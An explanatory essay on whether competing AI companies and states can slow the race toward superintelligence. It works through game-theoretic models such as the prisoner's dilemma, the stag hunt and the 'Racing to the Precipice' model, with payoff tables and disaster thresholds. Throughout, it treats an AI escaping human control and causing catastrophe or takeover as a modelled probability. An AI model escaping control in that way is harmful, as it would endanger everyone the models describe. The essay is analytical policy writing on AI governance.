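# Whether Competing Firms and States Can Restrain the Race to Build More Capable AI, and the Limits of Game Theory

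## What an AI race is and what restraint would mean

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are building AI systems of growing general ability. An AI race is a competition in which each developer makes its systems more capable as fast as it can because its rivals may do the same. Restraint means deliberately choosing to build more capable AI later, more slowly or not at all. Several people leading the race say they would welcome restraint but cannot practise it alone.

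The same people say that the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* collects other company heads' views on the odds of an AI takeover. Elon Musk of xAI has put them at 10 per cent or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has said they are "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks they are probably non-negligible. A disaster of this kind would harm every competitor, whoever caused it, yet all four companies are still building the technology.

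Their explanation is competition. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, Amodei among them, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz printed in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, described similar pressure that year. He told The Guardian that many corporate leaders privately wanted a pause but felt trapped.

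A developer could sincerely warn about AI and still race to build it, though some critics dismiss the warnings as marketing. Three economists whose work UChicago Harris (2026) describes found that a firm may keep racing even when it expects the result to be bad on average, because the disaster would reach it whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A developer may also think it is more careful than whoever would take its place. But anyone can say "we would stop if the others did", including a cynic, so only a developer's conduct can show whether it is sincere.

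### The competitors and what each could gain

The leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, compete for customers, researchers and capital. The Business Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Both sell models that automate increasingly complex work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

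Being first could matter more in AI than for most products because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI (it is "full" when no human takes part). If better AI speeds up its owner's research, a lead of a few months that would shrink in another industry might grow.

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot are some months behind the leading companies, want the same markets, and gain ground whenever those companies slow down. Many also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and run it. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear handing the lead to China, and that these open-weight models are closing the gap while putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. An agreement among only the American companies would not address that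 fear.

The American and Chinese governments stand to gain power by winning an AI race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that both would come to see economic and military dominance as the stakes, and that a country that fell months behind might never catch up. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The two militaries also have a more immediate reason to want capable AI. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. A military that had such a tool first could enter an adversary's networks before anyone fixed the flaws.

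Nobody knows how much first place is worth. Aschenbrenner's claim is a forecast about machines that did not exist when he made it, but competitors need only believe something like it to race. Governments also both compete and regulate. The United States competes with China, but it can pass laws that bind all American companies at once. No authority can bind both countries in the same way.

### The coordination problem and the multipolar trap

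The company heads describe a coordination problem, in which everyone would prefer that all change course together but nobody gains by changing course alone. An older name for this in writing about AI is the multipolar trap. "Multipolar" means that there are several independent actors, none of whom can impose an outcome on the rest. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in an essay that uses Moloch, the devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a metaphor for a system that everyone hates but nobody runs.

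In an example from *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month without pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, they earn nothing. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then one owner switches the filter off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. Other owners notice and do the same. Once 400 farms have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, less than the $700 they earned when every farm used a filter, and the farms still using filters earn $300.

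An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra pollution, a gain of $299 no matter how many others are filtering. Signing a pact does not change this. In Alexander's story, all but one of the owners sign a pact, the one who stays out earns $999, and the pact unravels.

Some differences between the lake and the AI race make restraint easier, and others make it harder. There are far fewer leading AI developers than fish farms, so each one's conduct matters more and the others can watch it more easily. But the fish farmers see their losses every month, while AI developers face a disaster that may never come and could be irreversible if it did.

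Competition of this kind can also use up effort without changing anyone's rank. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Moloch* describes scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications because their colleagues do, and who end up with less time and no more money. The corresponding danger in AI is unmindful acceleration, in which each party speeds up because the others do and nobody judges whether the speed is worth its risks. A government that chooses speed after weighing the chance of disaster against the chance of domination by a rival has made that judgment, though it may be wrong. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, hinted at how unmindful acceleration feels from the inside, remarking that big improvements in training used to seem too hard to find and that one might now wish they were harder.

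Some authors, including the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, use "multipolar" differently, to describe a future shaped by several superintelligent AI systems rather than dominated by one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think such a future would probably be safer for humanity. Their claim is about the AI systems, so it is compatible with thinking that competition among many developers is dangerous.

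### Pacing, pausing and banning

Restraint comes in degrees. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes it as continuing to train models while taking adequate time to align them (make their aims match what their designers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that this was done. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

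A pause is a temporary stop to raising capability. Tegmark's letter asked for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it, but the pause did not happen. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. A company can pause briefly by itself, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it interrupted its training after a security incident. But according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic holds that a credible pause across the whole field would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check that the others had stopped.

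A ban has no end date, though a later decision could lift it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, another signer of the July statement, said the world might urgently want either a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". The statement asks the US government to support work on the tools that pacing would need, but it doesn't ask for any of the three. Mowshowitz thinks it won broad support partly because it asks for so little.

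Pacing, the mildest grade of restraint, is probably the easiest to agree on politically, but it is harder than a ban to verify, meaning that it is harder for one party to check that another is keeping the agreement. Any large training run breaches a ban, whereas pacing requires an inspector to judge whether a permitted run is going too fast for the safety work beside it, which takes close access to a company's internal affairs. However, a successful cheat would gain the most under a ban, because everyone else would have stopped advancing.

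### Three games

Whether any of these agreements could hold depends on what each party would do given what it expects of the rest. Game theory is the study of such situations. A game has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how good each outcome is for each player. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a payoff can reflect money, victory or even guilt, so the theory does not assume that players are selfish. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be good for anyone, as in the equilibrium the fish farmers reach when every filter is off.

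In the games that matter most here, each of two players can cooperate or defect. In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can confess or keep silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a more everyday example. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, but each likes the other's colour better. Each would most like to have both caps. They must each decide whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect).

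Suppose Rose and Bill each value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If Rose gives Bill her cap, he ends with 3 by keeping his own and 2 by giving it to her. If she keeps hers, he ends with 1 by keeping his and 0 by giving it away. Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does. The same is true for Rose, so they both keep their caps and end with 1 each, when swapping would have given them 2 each. A promise to swap would not help, because each would still do better by breaking it.

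Repeated play can change this, because a player can punish a defection in a later round. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash replied that the result left open what would be rational in a game played only once.

In a **stag hunt**, each player does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. The textbook *Making Good Choices* gives the example of a group project that succeeds only if everyone contributes, so a member who learns that the others have left does better to leave too. In the original story, two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 2 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 1. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. The game has two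 equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

How much a hunter needs to trust the partner depends on what the hare is worth. If the partner will turn up with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 2*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 1, so the stag is the better bet only when *p* is above one half. If the hare is worth 1.5, the hunter needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. Promises can help, since a hunter who believes the partner's promise to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. They help less in a variant that Brian Skyrms describes in *The Stag Hunt*, where a hare hunter does better if the other hunts stag, and so has a motive to promise to hunt stag as well.

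In **chicken**, each player wants the other to give way, and the worst outcome for both comes when neither does. The name refers to two drivers who steer at each other to see who swerves. A milder example is two cars that meet in a narrow lane, where one has to reverse. In equilibrium, one driver reverses and the other drives on. A driver who can convince the other that they are unable to reverse gets to drive on, so both are tempted to try it.

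| Game | Best reply if the other cooperates | Best reply if the other defects | Equilibria (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | Defect | Cooperate | One defects and the other cooperates |

The policy needed to restrain an AI race depends heavily on which game describes it. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, an agreement to hold back needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, it may need only good evidence that the other side is also holding back. Axios calls the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it becomes a stag hunt once the players think disaster is likely enough and bad enough.

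That dispute bears on whether restraint can hold among rivals who do not trust one another. Both sides assume that the players can list their choices and rank the outcomes in advance, which is easy with caps and hares. It is a separate question whether people can do this for machines that may come to outthink them, and so whether they can use game theory to predict if restraint would hold.

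## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: two-player models of the race

The best-known argument that restraint cannot hold comes from Aschenbrenner. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a country that broke the treaty could reach superintelligence before anyone else responded, so each country would be tempted to break it and would fear that the others were about to. He adds that climate treaties have not gone well, even though he thinks they should be far easier.

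Hunter Ash, who rejects most worries about AI safety, argued in 2026 that deterrence of the kind used with nuclear weapons could restrain the race to superintelligence only if the chance of disaster were well above 50 per cent. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. With superintelligence, Ash says, building it and using it are the same act, so a country that kept its promise not to build it would have nothing to retaliate with.

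*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts this view into numbers before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best humans at all intellectual work.) In its table, two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But the four payoffs are fixed and already include the risk of disaster, so the table cannot show what happens as disaster becomes more likely.

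### How likely disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the chance of disaster a variable. Two players each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get 0. A player who wins with an AI it controls gains *W*, and the loser loses *W*. The winner's AI escapes control with probability *p*, in which case both players lose *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. Only the winner's AI counts, on the assumption that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from existing.

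These rules give four payoffs:

- **Both pause:** 0
- **Build alone:** (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*
- **Both build:** −*pD*, because the even chances of winning and losing *W* cancel out
- **Pause alone:** −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

Suppose the rival pauses. Pausing too is worth 0, so it is the better choice if building alone is worth less than 0, which happens when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. Rearranged, the condition is

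*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt. If winning is worth 1 and disaster costs 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 per cent. The payoffs on either side of it look like this:

| Outcome for one player | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Build alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

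At 5 per cent, a player whose rival has paused gains 0.5 by building. At 20 per cent, the same player expects to lose 1, even though it would certainly win the race. This directly answers Aschenbrenner's worry about treaty-breaking, because above the threshold a country that could build in secret without risk of discovery would still do better not to.

In both columns, however, building is better than pausing if the rival builds. The gain is (1 − *p*)*W*, which does not depend on *D* because the chance of disaster is *p* whether one player builds or both do. In this model, the prospect of disaster can restrain a player only if the rival might also hold back.

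The threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, Ash's figure. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1 per cent. The post treats nine times as a conservative guess, since disaster would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. One commenter pointed out that a leader might see it differently, because for someone alive today, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Two people who agree about *p* can therefore be playing different games. Amodei's 25 per cent makes the race a stag hunt for anyone who thinks disaster is more than three times as bad as winning is good. An estimate of 10 per cent, the bottom of Musk's range, does so only for someone who thinks it is more than nine times as bad.

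### How much trust a pause needs

Above the threshold a pause is possible, but mutual racing is still an equilibrium. The fact that developers are racing therefore doesn't show which game they are in. Grace (2026) makes a related complaint in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people take companies' racing as proof that speed benefits them, when going fast may not be good even for a selfish racer.

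What a player should do in a stag hunt depends on *q*, its confidence that the rival will pause. If the rival pauses, pausing saves the player *pD* − (1 − *p*)*W*. If the rival builds, pausing costs the player (1 − *p*)*W*. Weighting the first by *q* and the second by 1 − *q*, pausing is the better bet when

*q* > (1 − *p*)*W* / (*pD*).

With winning still worth 1 and disaster costing 9, the confidence needed falls quickly as disaster becomes likelier:

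| Chance of disaster (*p*) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

Just above the threshold, the change of game makes little practical difference, because few governments are 90 per cent sure that a rival will keep a promise about its most valuable technology. At 20 per cent, a player who thinks the rival is as likely to pause as not would do well to pause. Evidence that AI is dangerous lowers the confidence a player needs in its rival, so it can partly substitute for evidence that the rival is keeping its word, and vice versa.

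The post correctly notes that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, because it concerns a player whose rival has paused and who therefore cannot lose. But the confidence needed to pause does depend on how bad losing is. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would stay at 10 per cent, while the confidence needed at *p* = 20% would rise from 44 to 62 per cent. So the fear of being left permanently behind cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can keep the players from pausing.

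Trust is even harder with more rivals. If a developer faces four others, each independently 90 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all four pause is only 66 per cent.

### The Manhattan Trap

The LessWrong model does not assign values to *W* and *D*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone convinced by the case for racing should already think the prize is small and the danger large. The title refers to proposals for an American superintelligence project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A commission advising Congress on China endorsed the idea in 2024. Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions behind such proposals and work out what else follows from them. The assumptions are that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first.

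A rival that knows it is about to lose the ability to defend itself has a strong reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. A country that completed it would own a machine able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, and losing control of that machine would threaten the country as much as anyone else. Loss of control would also be more likely than usual, because an advantage can be decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, and that speed gives researchers the least time to work out how to control it. Whoever ran a successful project would also hold overwhelming power inside their own country, which in the American case could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

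Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state would do better on average by cooperating if it saw only slightly more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival would cooperate too. They also infer that inspection could sustain a treaty without the threat of punishment.

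That conclusion depends largely on the numbers 10 and 2, and another example from the same paper shows how easily it can fail. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. Suppose it also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will build, even though this puts humanity at risk. It would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building was below 10 per cent.

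The dangers of war and of losing control seem to me the stronger parts of the argument, because any government would count them as losses. The people deciding whether to build may not see a concentration of power as a loss, since they may expect to hold that power themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the same case from the opposite side, by doubting that the advantage would be decisive. They suggest that dominating a rival might take a very large lead, and that rivals could prevent one by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. In their revised table, mutual racing is worth 1 to each country instead of 2, and racing alone is worth 3 instead of 4, the same as mutual restraint. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance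 that the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore has to rest on their other claims, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

### Where the RAND models and Tan disagree

In the models so far, holding back means that nobody builds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes instead that one of two countries is bound to develop AGI. Each country chooses only its pace, either a baseline or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives *A*, the other receives a smaller amount *B*, and if either has accelerated, both suffer a shared loss *c*. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*.

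By accelerating alone, a country raises its chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the value of that improvement exceeds the shared cost:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and *x* is 25 per cent, the improvement is worth 2. If the shared cost is 1, a country gets 7 by accelerating alone and 6 if both keep to the baseline, so both accelerate and get 5. If the shared cost is 3, accelerating alone brings only 5, so both keeping to the baseline becomes an equilibrium. The temptation to defect is weaker here than in the LessWrong model because accelerating alone improves a country's odds without guaranteeing victory, and because coming second is still worth something.

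Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning something from ordinary AI progress along the way. Compared with a single round, this makes restraint easier if the baseline pace earns more in the meantime than accelerating does, and harder if it earns less, as may well be the case for companies selling AI. Suppose the shared cost is 1, as in the case above where a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, both can stay at the baseline as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the baseline has to earn at least 1 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

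A second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is gloomier. It models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and powerful new weapons that come with AI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

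In both papers, shared danger makes cooperation possible. Abraham and colleagues include it from the start, while Root adds it last, which explains most of the difference in tone. The papers differ more deeply about repetition. The most likely reason is that Abraham and colleagues allow for rounds in which steady progress is rewarded, whereas Root's rounds bring chances to sabotage a rival or acquire a destabilising weapon.

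Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two players are close to AGI, and the first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and brings the leader a prize *V*, and otherwise both players lose *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- **Leader:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** −(1 − π)*D*

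The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however bad the disaster would be. Suppose that the AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe, deploying it costs 1, and disaster brings a loss of 20. A player will deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.25, but should expect to lose overall unless the prize is worth more than 6.25. Doubling the loss from disaster raises the second threshold to 11.25 and leaves the first unchanged. The gap between the two thresholds, which Tan calls the "suicide region", therefore grows as disaster gets worse.

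This uses the same algebra as the stag-hunt models, though it seems to contradict them. In the LessWrong model too, *D* drops out once the rival is building. Tan's follower always faces a rival who deploys, so his model has no outcome in which nobody does. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while his own model takes the rival's acceleration as given. The disagreement is therefore about whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop. That may be impossible in the final days before a deployment, but a company that is training a model today can halt next week, and a government can change its policy, so it is a mistake to assume throughout the race that the rival cannot be persuaded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival who is certain to race, because they hold that no rival is certain to do so.

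### A moratorium that somebody still wins

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would each have an interest in accepting a moratorium on superintelligence. The main variables in their model are the capability gap between the states and three others. The winner's advantage, *w*, runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of disaster, *C*, is measured against a safe victory worth 1. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence is σ, and the higher it is, the less sure the stronger or faster state is to win. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing disaster, which falls to zero if it wins after pausing.

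A pause in this model is a delay for the sake of safety, after which the contest still has a winner. Suppose that the rival would win with probability *r* if both states behaved alike. A state whose rival pauses then does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ (*w* / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*r* − 1.

Above a second, usually much higher threshold, a state should pause even if its rival races. For two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the published formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, both pause, whatever each expects the other to do.

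In the LessWrong model no disaster, however costly, makes it sensible to pause against a rival who is building. A costly enough disaster can do so in the moratorium model, because a state that pauses alone there still has about an 18 per cent chance of beating an equal rival that races, and if it wins there is no disaster. The models are much closer on when a mutual pause is stable. With a 15 per cent risk and payoffs converted to the same scale, the threshold is about 2.3 in the LessWrong model and 1.6 in the moratorium model. The LessWrong threshold is higher because a player who builds alone in that model is certain to win, while a state that races alone in the moratorium model wins about 82 per cent of the time.

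Uncertainty favours restraint. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because speeding up is worth less when nobody knows how far away the finish is. Sharing the benefits also favours restraint. If *w* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues think room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly see disaster as a serious harm. They point to the open letters of 2023, to a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and to the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. This is fairly weak evidence about *C*. Voters and scientists can be alarmed while the officials who would sign a moratorium still consider losing military superiority the greater danger, and a government gives up far less by creating an institute than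 by surrendering its lead.

### Unequal rivals and different estimates of risk

Few real rivals are equal and hold the same beliefs, although assuming they do makes them easier to model. In the moratorium model, one state can be so far ahead that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, this leader should pause, whatever the laggard does, once the cost of disaster exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing until the cost exceeds about 3.6, because it has a good chance of winning only if it is reckless. Between those two costs, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

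In the LessWrong model, the leader is harder to persuade. A player with an 80 per cent chance of winning would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause whenever *p* is below about 6 per cent (again with disaster nine times as bad as winning is good). The models give different results because a pause affects the lead differently in each. In the LessWrong model nobody ever builds, so the leader gives up a prize it would probably have won, whereas in the moratorium model the leader stays ahead and wins safely most of the time. Negotiators would have to settle what any real pause does to the lead, because a pause that preserves today's ranking will appeal more to the United States than to China, while one that gives the laggard time to catch up will appeal more to China.

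Disagreement about *p* can be just as damaging. Suppose one player puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. The first faces a prisoner's dilemma and builds whatever the other does. The second would pause if the first did, but it knows the first will build, so it does better to build too. A joint pause therefore fails if one player isn't worried enough, however worried the other is.

Published estimates are further apart than that. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent, a forecasting group's estimate of 25 per cent for an AI takeover by 2100, and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 per cent for a race at full speed. The questions differed somewhat, since the last estimate assumes that nobody slows down. Still, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the survey medians do not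 exceed the threshold and the other two figures are far above it. All of this also assumes that a government can estimate *p* at all.

A player who trusts its own AI more than its rival's has an extra motive to be first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their companies in such terms. In the LessWrong model, if both players think that any winner's AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing disaster, each needs to be 63 per cent sure that the other will pause before it pauses itself. If each instead puts the risk from its own AI at 15 per cent and from the other's at 25 per cent, the confidence needed rises to 71 per cent, even though both now think the race is more dangerous overall. Warnings about AI could therefore speed up the race if every developer thinks they apply only to other developers.

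### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

The models so far assume that the AI that comes second is harmless, which is true only if the first superintelligence can stop all the others. If the loser's AI can also escape control and cause a disaster, a second racer adds danger, and the argument that joining a race doesn't reduce safety no longer works.

Suppose that each AI has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing disaster, whichever finishes first. The chance of disaster is 20 per cent if one player builds and 36 per cent if both do. If disaster has a payoff of −9, a player who joins a racing rival now has an expected payoff of −3.24, while one who stays out expects −2.6. Pausing is better even against a rival who is building, so neither player needs to trust the other to pause. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this a "Harmony" game, in which mutual pausing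 is the only equilibrium.

More generally, let *k* be the chance that a losing AI which has escaped control causes a disaster. If *p* is above both the original threshold and *W*/(*kD*), pausing is the best choice whatever the rival does. The second threshold is about 11 per cent if *k* is 1, which removes almost the whole stag hunt, and about 22 per cent if *k* is one half. Tan's result weakens in the same way, because joining the race now changes a player's expected loss from disaster. Even if its own AI were harmless, a second racer could add danger by frightening the leader into cutting corners, but a model can show this only if developers choose how careful to be.

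## Models of rivals who trade safety for speed

A developer that has decided to build can still choose how careful to be. Testing and securing an AI system take staff and computing power that could have gone into making it more capable, so a developer with rivals close behind has a reason to do less of both. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive, and much of the later work starts from its model.

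"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, regardless of the other teams' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team.

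The maximum µ represents how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is small, almost any team can overtake the others by dropping its precautions, but when µ is well above 1, a skilled team can take every precaution and still beat a weak team that takes none.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example, where the payoffs were 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for disaster, enmity would be only 0.2, because losing is two points worse than winning and disaster is ten points worse.

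### A race between two teams

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same safety level *s*, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, and each extra win is worth *s* to it. The cut also adds one point of disaster risk in the half of races the team would have won anyway. The team gains *s* points and loses half a point, so both teams keep cutting until *s* falls to one half, which leaves the winner's AI with a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

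Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety, because each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But if one team then cut its safety to 0.9, it would win about 60 per cent of the time and its expected payoff would rise to 0.54. The teams therefore face something close to a prisoner's dilemma over how carefully to build, rather than whether to build.

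With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), capped at 1. Halving enmity in the example would remove the danger. Raising the number of teams to five would cut safety to 0.2, because a team that expects to win only one race in five loses little by making its own AI more dangerous.

### Knowing how far along a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this state of ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That was reasonable in 2013, but developers can now measure their own models, and anyone can measure the models that rivals have released.

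A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. With two teams and an enmity of 1, it sets its safety at half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at its margin over the next team divided by the enmity, again up to 1. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, its safety is 0.6. To draw level, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, and a win would then be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so the rival has no reason to try. If the margin shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

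For two teams, the published formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, teams are safest when they know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. If they know their own, it is less clear whether they should also know their rivals'. Disaster happens mainly when every team is weak if teams know only their own skill, and when the top two are close if they know everyone's. As skill becomes more important, the first situation becomes rare faster than the second, so keeping skill secret from rivals is safer in the lower half of the table.

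Extra teams make the race more dangerous in most cases, but if teams know only their own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might sometimes benefit from keeping what they know secret, but that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. That drawback may matter more to anyone who wants restraint. An inspector who checks whether a developer is holding back will usually also learn how advanced its models are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms adjust their speed continuously, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

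### More firms, and limits on computing power

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that a firm may race towards an outcome it expects to be bad. Firms in their model divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom". When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of AGI to them turns negative, but they still race for it.

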